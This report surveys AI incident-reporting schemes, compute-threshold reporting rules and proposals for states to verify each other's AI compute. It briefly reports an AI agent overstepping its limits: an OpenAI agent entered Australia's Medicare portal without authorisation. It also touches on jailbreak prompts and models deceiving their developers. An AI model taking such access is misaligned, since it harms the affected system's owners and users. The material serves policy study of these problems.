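The monitor works quite differently from the volunteer databases. It takes clusters of news articles from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day. One language model discards clusters that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and if most of the articles' labels differ from the cluster's, the cluster's label changes. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents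 and Hazards Monitor* gives an average of around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another. The AI Incident Database added fewer than two a day in the summer of 2026.

By November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards. Some are probably duplicates, because an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry. The monitor is faster than the volunteers but lacks their judgement, and like them it misses events that the press doesn't report. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of events, and it is preparing to accept direct submissions on the new form.

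### What companies tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum tries to gather information that journalists cannot see. In March 2025 it announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a system, and potentially dangerous capabilities.

The Forum distinguishes this information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Suppose a company finds a prompt that bypasses its model's safety training, and suspects that the prompt works on competitors' models too. Warning the competitors is information sharing, which is most useful before anyone is harmed. If a criminal has already used the prompt to cause serious damage, the company may have to tell a public authority, which is incident reporting. Blocking the prompt, closing the criminal's account and helping the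 victims are incident response. A company can do any one of these without the others.

The distinction is sensible, and it also suits the companies. Firms will probably tell each other more if regulators and the press can't see what they share. But the public has no record for judging how much the members share, and companies outside the Forum get no warning. The agreement is also no substitute for reporting to an authority that can order a company to stop.

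### The duties as they stand

The EU's reporting limits of two, ten and fifteen days for high-risk AI systems came from its product law rather than from the AI incident databases. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation has the same three limits: two days for a serious threat to public health, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. The Commission officials who drafted the AI Act knew product law well and were extending it. Their first draft, in April 2021, already required reports within fifteen days, almost two years before the OECD set up its expert group.

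That duty does not yet apply to any provider. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law delayed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Since August 2025, a separate rule has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and most of its large competitors have signed, sets specific deadlines. It uses the same three time limits and adds a fourth, of five days, for serious cybersecurity breaches.

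California's first incident-reporting bill would have required reports within 72 hours, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended a system for reporting adverse events. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, then put a reporting duty into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. In this case outsiders did help bring about a law, although the governor had invited them. The duty covers only developers above a compute threshold, who since January 2026 have had 15 days to report an incident.

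New York kept the 72-hour reporting deadline. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company that operates in both states will have to meet the shorter deadline for nearly the same list of events. Illinois has since passed a law as well.

| Scheme | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
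| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Authority of the member state where the incident happened | Authorities must protect trade secrets |
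| EU, most capable general-purpose models (since August 2025) | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As above |
| California (since January 2026) | Death or injury from loss of control, or from theft of or tampering with a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially raises such a risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
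| New York (from January 2027) | California's definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office issues a yearly report |
| Frontier Model Forum (since 2025) | Vulnerabilities, threats, dangerous capabilities | None | Other member companies | Members only |

Congress has passed no equivalent. In 2024 Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a public database to which companies could report AI incidents voluntarily. A House bill would have had NIST develop a similar process. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, even though neither would have required companies to report incidents. The idea still comes up at workshops. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), presented at a NIST meeting on incident management, suggested a mandatory, federally overseen repository, among other measures.

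On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor may well find incidents that a company has not disclosed. But no court can enforce the accord, so it does not fill the gap that the federal bills left.

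### An agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

All the deadlines above run from when the company knows, so the weeks between 18 June and August would not have counted against OpenAI. The next table assumes that each limit applied and shows the last day OpenAI could have reported if it learned of the access on 1 August or 31 August.

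| Limit | Source | If known on 1 August | If known on 31 August | Would 10 September have been in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | California, imminent danger | 2 August | 1 September | No |
| 2 days | EU, infrastructure | 3 August | 2 September | No |
| 72 hours | New York | 4 August | 3 September | No |
| 5 days | EU code, cybersecurity | 6 August | 5 September | No |
| 10 days | EU, death | 11 August | 10 September | Only if known on 31 August |
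| 15 days | California; EU, other harms | 16 August | 15 September | Only if known on 26 August or later |

New York's reporting deadline gives companies a little more time than it appears to, because the countdown starts when the company determines that a reportable incident has occurred. If a developer spends two weeks working out what its agent did, the countdown might start only after that.

It is much less clear that any of these laws would have required a report. California's was in force and covers OpenAI. But unauthorised access to a website is not a death or an injury, and neither was the imagined intrusion at the port near Shanghai. The clause on deception requires a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from one event. New York will use the same definition. On the most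 natural reading, a company could let an agent into a foreign health system without having to report it to either state.

The European rules come closer to applying. Under the code of practice, access to a health portal could be a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. Exposure of patients' records could also breach privacy laws, in which case the deadline would be fifteen days. But the EU's definition refers to EU law, and the people at risk were Australians.

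California's law sends incident reports to the state government in Sacramento, New York's sends them to a state financial regulator, and the EU's sends them to the AI Office in Brussels. None of these laws requires the company to inform the government whose system the agent entered, even though that government would need to check its records and fix the vulnerability. Australia therefore depended on OpenAI's willingness to tell it, and a report that met every deadline would not have changed that.

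The case also shows that if the reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of an incident, a company that rarely examines its agents' logs is safer from penalties than one that checks them every day. A shorter deadline would make this problem worse. Requiring companies to monitor their agents, or to keep logs that an inspector can read, would do more about the weeks lost in June and July than cutting the deadline from fifteen days to three.

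### Compulsory, voluntary or both

Supporters of compulsory reporting argue that it would capture information the volunteer databases cannot. According to Carnegie Mellon's slides, a mandatory repository would hold first-hand, validated reports that someone could investigate. A legal duty also removes the disadvantage a company faces when it is the only one to disclose its incidents.

Critics reply that a company under threat of a fine will report as little as it can. They expect its lawyers to read the definition narrowly and admit nothing in the report, and the engineers who know what went wrong to keep it out of their emails. Wei and Heim's finding that few systems manage both to punish and to learn supports this objection. The usual answer is to separate the two purposes. A regulator receives named reports of serious harm, while a different body with no power to punish collects anonymous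 accounts of near misses. Carnegie Mellon suggests such a de-identified channel for engineers and whistleblowers. It would work less well in AI than in aviation, which has dozens of airlines and thousands of flights a day. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so an anonymous account of an unusual failure may identify its source to anyone in the business.

Governments can start a purely voluntary system before they agree on definitions. Its supporters also say that AI changes too quickly for a fixed legal list, and the Medicare case supports this, since California's list was less than a year old and already didn't cover it. But regulators can revise a list, and a voluntary system gives them no way to make a company with something to hide report its incidents. Voluntary reports will come mostly from firms that are already careful, and careless firms that report nothing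 will appear to have had no incidents.

Officials worry more than scholars do about the volume of reports. If every wrong answer from a chatbot were reportable, a small office could not keep up. The databases already handle this problem by treating repeated failures of the same system as variants of one incident. A law could similarly require an individual report for each new kind of failure and a periodic total for familiar ones. Someone would still have to decide which failures count as familiar, and the company has an interest in that decision.

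Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, propose that companies be required to report certain incidents and allowed to report others voluntarily, and that members of the public be able to report what happened to them. They specify what a compulsory report must contain and use the same content to guide the other two kinds, so that the records can be combined. The OECD's form serves a similar purpose across borders. Frase worked on both proposals, so their resemblance is not entirely a coincidence.

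Reports from the public are useful because victims often know about a harm before the company does. A further objection to these reports is that victims seldom know which model was involved or why it failed, but an editor or official can label the account as an allegation, as the AI Incident Database does, and then ask the company for the missing details. A regulator could require the company to answer, which a volunteer editor cannot do.

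The mixture seems the best of the three, mainly because each channel catches events that the others miss. Its voluntary part is the hardest to get right, because companies give something up when they report a near miss and so need an incentive. None of the legal duties in the table gives AI developers anything like the limited immunity available in American aviation.

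## Reporting large training runs to governments

Incident reports describe what has already gone wrong. Requiring developers to report their largest training runs as well could let officials examine a powerful model before anyone outside the company used it. Researchers in universities, think tanks and AI companies proposed this requirement, and President Biden imposed one in the United States in October 2023. There is good evidence that outsiders helped write it. It is much less clear that they supplied its best-known number, the threshold of 10^26 operations, although a research paper had published that figure three months earlier.

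### From monitoring to reporting

Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should hire people and build tools to track AI themselves. Most of their examples concerned subjects such as bias in face recognition, but they also discussed compute. The abilities of language models grew fairly predictably with the computing power used to train them, so officials who knew where companies were using a lot of it would know early who was likely to build highly capable systems.

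The two authors proposed no threshold and no duty to report. Officials would estimate compute from published papers, and a footnote ruled out "privileged access to internal IP". This method depended on companies publishing enough detail. By 2024, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out, most well-known commercial models were released without a compute figure.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) went further that July. It suggested reporting requirements, audits and whistleblower protection as ways to give regulators a clearer view of how companies develop the most advanced models. Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab, and a ninth had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Whittlestone was also an author, and Clark commented on a draft.

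Some of the authors also knew government well. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft sat on Biden's council of science advisers. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer, had run export controls at the Commerce Department, which would later receive the reports. The paper warned that rules based on companies' expertise may favour those companies.

The paper gives the figure of 10^26 FLOP in an appendix on how a law might define the models it covers. It makes no "definite recommendation" and offers the number as an example of one simple approach. It estimates that this much compute would cost about $100 million or more. A developer can calculate a run's compute before training starts, and anyone who can afford a run that large can afford to comply with the rules. But as algorithms improve, models below a fixed threshold become more capable. The paper suggests lowering the threshold by a formula tied to models' test scores.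 It also notes that someone could take a freely available model just below the threshold and train it further.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) made a related proposal, that cloud companies be required to check customers who use more than a set amount of compute. The companies can easily add up this use because they bill for chips by the hour. Biden's order contained a similar measure for foreign customers. The paper came out in the same month as the order, so any influence would have had to come through earlier drafts or conversations.

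### Estimating a run from the model's size

Besides counting chips and hours, one can estimate a training run's compute from the size of the model and of its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words the model learns from. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out the adjustments.

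Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is roughly the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model that Meta released in 2024:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American figure of 10^26. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example, working at 40 per cent of their peak, would take about 104 days to do that much computation. A regulator who knows both the model's size and the number of chips can therefore check the estimate based on size against the one based on chips.

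The formula is approximate, and miscounting the parameters can make it misleading. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those should be counted. If the model above used 40 billion parameters per token, the result would be 3.6 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated how much training runs at the two thresholds would cost. Assuming Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, plus 50% for failed runs and other mishaps, he got about $10 million for 10^25 and $104 million for 10^26. On those assumptions, the example would cost about $37 million. Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

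### What the rules require

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs to the Commerce Department. A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to describe the work and its security measures, say who held the finished model's parameters, and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), no model had officially been reported above the 10^26 threshold by July 2024.

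The *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* set a separate threshold for computing clusters. It covered machines in one data centre with network links of over 100 gigabits a second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. Owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, would meet the threshold. Running at 40 per cent of peak, it would complete a 10^26-operation training run in 29 days.

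The two thresholds are easy to confuse. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gives the threshold for models as 10^26 operations per second, but 10^26 is the total number of operations in the training run.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed updated technical thresholds for the reporting duty, according to the legal publisher LexBlog. The draft rule would have required quarterly reports on training runs and clusters under way or planned for the next six months. It would have raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits a second. Under the draft, companies would also calculate peak performance without "sparsity", a chip feature that doubles the advertised speed but rarely helps with training. Clark had run into this problem in his own calculation, where the H100's advertised speed was twice the relevant one.

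The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* had warned that a new administration or a court might overturn the reporting requirement. It also noted that the office receiving the reports had not been given the job or the resources to coordinate a response.

The European duty is harder to remove because it is in a statute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer can argue that the model is not especially risky, and the Commission can also designate models below the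 threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of covered models must also test them, reduce their risks and keep them secure.

A company that modifies another company's model can come under the same rules. Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, reports that the Commission's guidance sets the cutoff at a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the time, the AI Office knew of no modification that large.

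| Rule | Threshold | What the government learns about training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models; clusters at 10^20 a second | Current and planned runs, security, test results; location and size of clusters | Revoked January 2025 |
| US draft rule, 2024 | 10^26 operations; clusters above 10^20 a second | Quarterly reports on current and planned activity | Never completed |
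| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks, with evidence; technical records on request | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | No notice of a run | In force since January 2026 |

California's SB 53 takes its 10^26 threshold from federal policy and uses it to determine which developers must publish safety information and report incidents. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of some risk assessments. New York's law uses the same threshold. Neither state requires developers to report that they are starting a large training run. That was the main requirement of Biden's order, and it no longer applies anywhere in the United States.

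### Where the numbers came from

The White House could easily have arrived at 10^26 without copying it from *Frontier AI Regulation*, even though the paper came first, used the same number and had authors with connections in Washington. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the largest model then on the market, at about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone who wanted a round power of ten that would cover the next generation of models but not the existing ones would have chosen 10^26.

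The White House did want to set the threshold above existing models. In July 2023 it had persuaded seven companies to make voluntary safety commitments, several of which applied only to models more powerful than any already released. The order's threshold for biological models probably had a different source, because Anderljung and colleagues left such narrow models to other rules.

The evidence about RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, is more direct. It comes largely from a 2024 letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz cites a Politico report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting duty. According to the letter, Matheny had said that RAND helped with the order, while a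 RAND spokesperson mentioned only initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order.

Cruz's letter is a hostile source, which presents the order as part of a campaign of censorship and stresses RAND's links to Anthropic and OpenAI. But RAND also says it advised on the order, so the disagreement is about how much it contributed. Cruz adds that the order contains all six recommendations from a RAND researcher's Senate testimony of 19 September, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Biden signed the order less than six weeks later, and the testimony may have repeated advice that the White House already had.

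People had also moved between these organisations. Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown research centre he had founded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy, a foundation with money from a Facebook co-founder who had also invested in Anthropic, funded both CSET and RAND's work on AI. Lazzaro (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. These connections explain how a think tank's ideas could reach the drafters quickly, but they don't establish that a donor dictated a clause.

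The evidence that RAND shaped the reporting duty is therefore stronger than the evidence that *Frontier AI Regulation* supplied the threshold. Cruz's letter does not say who chose 10^26. The White House would probably have asked for safety-test results even without RAND, since it was already seeking testing commitments from the companies. It is less clear whether the White House would have made reporting compulsory.

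The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act required developers to record the computing power they had used. RCG, a Spanish-speaking research group on catastrophic risks, suggested building on that clause with an initial threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which only seven models then exceeded. In November 2023, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, the Parliament's two lead negotiators responded to member states' proposals with four criteria of their own, all with firm thresholds. RCG may have helped make a compute threshold seem reasonable, but the final figure was 10^25 FLOP, ten times what it had suggested. When the negotiators reached a deal that December, Hacker (2023) complained that even models at 10^24 FLOP carried risks that should not be left to self-regulation.

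### The dispute over thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* in 2023. A year later she argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute thresholds as a measure of risk. She had not necessarily changed her mind, because the paper said that its authors did not all endorse every claim in it. Her main objection, which later developments have mostly strengthened, is that capability no longer follows training compute closely.

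A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a developer could match a late-2023 model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP three years later. The new model would fall far below California's threshold, although it could do the same things. Better data and more efficient designs have a similar effect, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes.

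Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to calculate. The model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, so the developer spends compute on text that was never in the original training data. California counts this later training towards its threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) records a continuing disagreement about whether other rules should do so. A similar problem arises when a small model learns from a large model's answers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised after Trump revoked the order) proposes adding the large model's training compute to the small model's total.

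Compute used to run a model is even harder to fit into a training threshold. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. A 400-billion-parameter model uses about 4 × 10^14 operations to produce a 500-token answer, but about 8 × 10^16 if it first generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The second answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same.

Supporters of thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler describe training compute as an "initial filter" that officials can use to choose which models to examine, before relying on tests to judge the risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told the Associated Press that the number was "sort of the best thing we have". The filter argument is a good answer to critics who worry that thresholds will catch harmless models. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen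 if a model needed 10^26 operations to cure cancer. Under a reporting rule, its developer would have to submit paperwork and test results, but could continue the research.

The case for using a compute threshold as a filter is weaker when a dangerous model falls below it, because no one will examine a model that the filter has missed. SB 1047 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a minimum training cost of $100 million, and Governor Newsom wrote in his 2024 veto that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Senator Wiener had argued that existing models below the threshold had already been tested for hazardous abilities. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it gives little assurance about more efficient later ones. Newsom nevertheless signed SB 53 the following year with the same compute threshold, perhaps because that law requires much less of developers.

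A fixed threshold also catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 165 models above the lower threshold and 81 above the higher one. Regulators could end up with a long list of ordinary models and still miss a small, unusually capable one. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, expects the EU's thresholds to quickly become a poor guide to risk.

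Raising the threshold would shorten the list but miss more small models. Heim and Koessler propose that regulators revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. In California, a state department can only recommend a change, which legislators must then pass. The EU's rules are better suited to using the threshold as a filter, because the Commission can adjust it and correct individual mistakes, either by designating a model below it or by accepting a developer's case for excluding one above it. But the Commission can designate a smaller model only if it knows the model exists, and developers have no duty to notify it of models below the threshold.

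Some researchers want companies to report more than compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for mandatory reporting of AI systems' capabilities, companies' hardware stocks, and incidents, but concedes that tests often miss important capabilities. A developer can calculate compute before training begins, when there is not yet a model to test.

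## Proposals for states to declare computing power to each other

In Europe, companies that train the largest models have to notify the authorities. No government has promised to tell a rival how much computing power its country has for AI and what companies there use it for. Researchers have nevertheless worked out such declarations, and ways to check them, in considerable detail. Many of these researchers think governments may one day want to limit AI development, and doubt that any government would restrict its own companies if it suspected a rival of continuing in secret.

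In an early proposal from 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, suggested that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they were training and that the developer keep a record of how it had trained the model. An inspector could later repeat a small part of the training and check the result against the saved copies. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could stockpile them without inspectors knowing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites Shavit for the idea of repeating part of the work. The main difficulty with this idea is finding a computer for the inspector to use, because the developer would have to hand over code and data, and both governments would need to be confident that the machine could not leak them.

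### Four things to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four checks. It covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes most universities and small firms. Three of its five authors work at RAND, whose staff advised the White House on its 2023 order.

Suppose a government declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, on which a company spent 90 days training one model. An inspector would want to know whether the company trained the model as it described. If the rules require a safety test, the inspector would also want to confirm the result and check that the company tested the declared model, not a less dangerous one. The same chips may have done other work that the government didn't declare. The government may also have left out another data centre, or a large number of chips spread over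 many small sites.

These checks need different evidence. Repeating part of the training helps to confirm what the company said about its model, but it can't reveal a second data centre. Satellite photographs may reveal one, though they don't show what anyone does inside it. Baker and colleagues point out that a state could pass all four checks and still build something dangerous if the rules were badly chosen.

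### What a false utilisation figure can hide

Researchers call the search for undeclared work at a declared site "compute accounting". The operator lists everything its chips did. The inspector confirms as much of the list as possible, then works out whether the chip time that remains unconfirmed is enough for a forbidden training run.

Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak rate. Engineers call the share of the peak rate that a chip achieves its "utilisation". If each of the 10,000 chips has a peak of 10^15 operations a second, as before, running them for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation again gives about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

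Now suppose the operator declares a single run of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and claims a utilisation of 25 per cent. The figures are consistent, because at 25 per cent the run would have kept all the chips busy for the full 90 days. But if the chips actually achieved 40 per cent, they finished the declared run in about 56 days and had 34 days left for a secret one. Smaller lies also hide a lot of computation:

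| Claimed utilisation (true figure 40%) | Declared run | Hidden run | Chip time for the hidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 2 days |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 11 days |
| 25% | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 34 days |

The hidden run in the last row is above the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

An inspector could test the claim by repeating a sample of the declared work on similar chips and timing it, but a dishonest operator would then submit deliberately slow code. Baker and colleagues therefore want a way to estimate the best utilisation a given job could reach on a given cluster, and how much power the cluster should draw while running it. They list this as an unsolved research problem. Scher and Thiergart doubt that an inspector could distinguish one kind of work from another using power readings alone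 if a state was trying to disguise it, although temporary access to the code would help.

An honest operator and an inspector can also disagree about utilisation. Training programs often repeat some calculations to save memory, and the figure depends on whether the repeats are counted. A gap of a few percentage points might therefore come from a secret training run or from a difference in bookkeeping. The plutonium declarations have a similar problem, since a 5 per cent error in a large stock amounts to enough material for many bombs.

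### Six layers of evidence

No single method covers all four checks well, so Baker and colleagues propose six and call them layers.

| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip logs traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Clearest view of what the chip does | A supplier may have tampered with the design; insecure chips may need replacing |
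| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Engineers could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work; secure computers repeat samples of it | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Both sides need computers they trust; some technical problems are unsolved |
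| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | A state can do it alone | Hostile, and hard for third parties to confirm |

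Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent. If they were fully independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time (0.5^6). But a state that ran its secret project with a small, loyal and closely watched staff might defeat the whistleblowers, the interviews and the foreign spies together. The three technical layers would then miss the violation 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5^3), even if they worked as intended. Those three may not be fully independent of each other either, because a state that can secretly alter a server room can interfere with both the taps and the sensors.

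The human methods are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could evade the technical methods until there is substantial progress on the research problems they list. Many of those problems concern devices that nobody has yet built or seriously tested against attack.

### Counting chips or asking them where they are

Before inspectors can check how a country uses its chips, they have to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart compare two ways of locating them. In the low-tech version, foreign inspectors visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately, but it requires physical access.

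In the high-tech version, each chip exchanges messages with servers at known places, and the servers time the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second cannot be more than 150 kilometres away. The owner can delay a chip's reply to make it seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer. The owner does not have to let anyone into the building, and the other government may learn only which region the chip is in.

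The weak point is the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity. Someone who extracts the key can put it in another computer near the server and move the real chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need better protection against this. They also prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. A search for very large buildings might miss a dozen ordinary ones with a few thousand chips each.

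Either method establishes only where a chip is. It could be training a forbidden model at exactly the address in the declaration.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. They were more hopeful about a secure monitoring processor attached to an existing chip, and thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. They also expected that governments could often make up for missing technology by granting more access. This is true, but politicians would then have to agree to that access.

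### A treaty drafted in advance

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, published the text of a proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop the development of such AI, for decades if necessary. States would declare their computing power to help achieve this.

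Any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government has declared. Within 120 days, each government would hand over a register of these clusters, with their locations, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where available. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction.

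The draft would leave training runs below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted and ban those above 10^24. Runs between those limits would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ban would start at a tenth of the threshold in EU law and a hundredth of the one in California law, so it would cover many runs that those laws do not.

The 16-chip limit follows from these figures. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Few individuals own that many, so the rule would hardly affect hobbyists. Scher and colleagues treat all the draft's numbers as guesses that need further study.

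Small clusters are much harder to find than large ones. Satellites can spot a data centre with 10,000 chips, but 16 chips draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car on a home charger. To find clusters that small, officials would have to rely on sales records, informers and inspections. Scher and colleagues expect the largest clusters to be under monitoring on the first day but allow up to two years to find the smallest, well beyond the register's 120-day deadline. A government could therefore miss some clusters by mistake, and its rival would have to decide whether it was cheating.

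Compute accounting could not enforce such a low limit by itself, because at the 10,000-chip site a run of 10^24 FLOP amounts to only 1.3 percentage points of utilisation over 90 days. The draft therefore also lets the technical body slow down the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, chips exchange far more data when they train a model than when they run a finished one, so a company with slow connections could keep serving customers but could not train a large new model. This looks more robust than accounting for enforcing a ban, but it would not help under a treaty that let companies keep training and only required them to declare it. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

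An appendix describes one possible path by which governments might work up to the treaty in stages. In the second stage, the United States and China would give each other confidential yearly accounts of their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres. They would also announce major training runs in advance. Neither side would have to limit anything. These confidence-building measures resemble the missile-launch notices of the Cold War and seem much easier to adopt than the treaty.

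### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published its own scheme, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 as a story about the years up to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

In the story, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and searchers trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent. The two governments move these chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side's auditors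 can inspect the other side's facilities.

Under Plan A, companies keep training models at the whitesites, up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause when the models are about as capable as the best humans, and use those models to work on making more powerful ones safe.

The plan assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5 per cent of its chips and uses them for the most dangerous military AI it can build. The project calculates that such an effort would take more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the danger from untracked chips depends on their number, not their share of the total.

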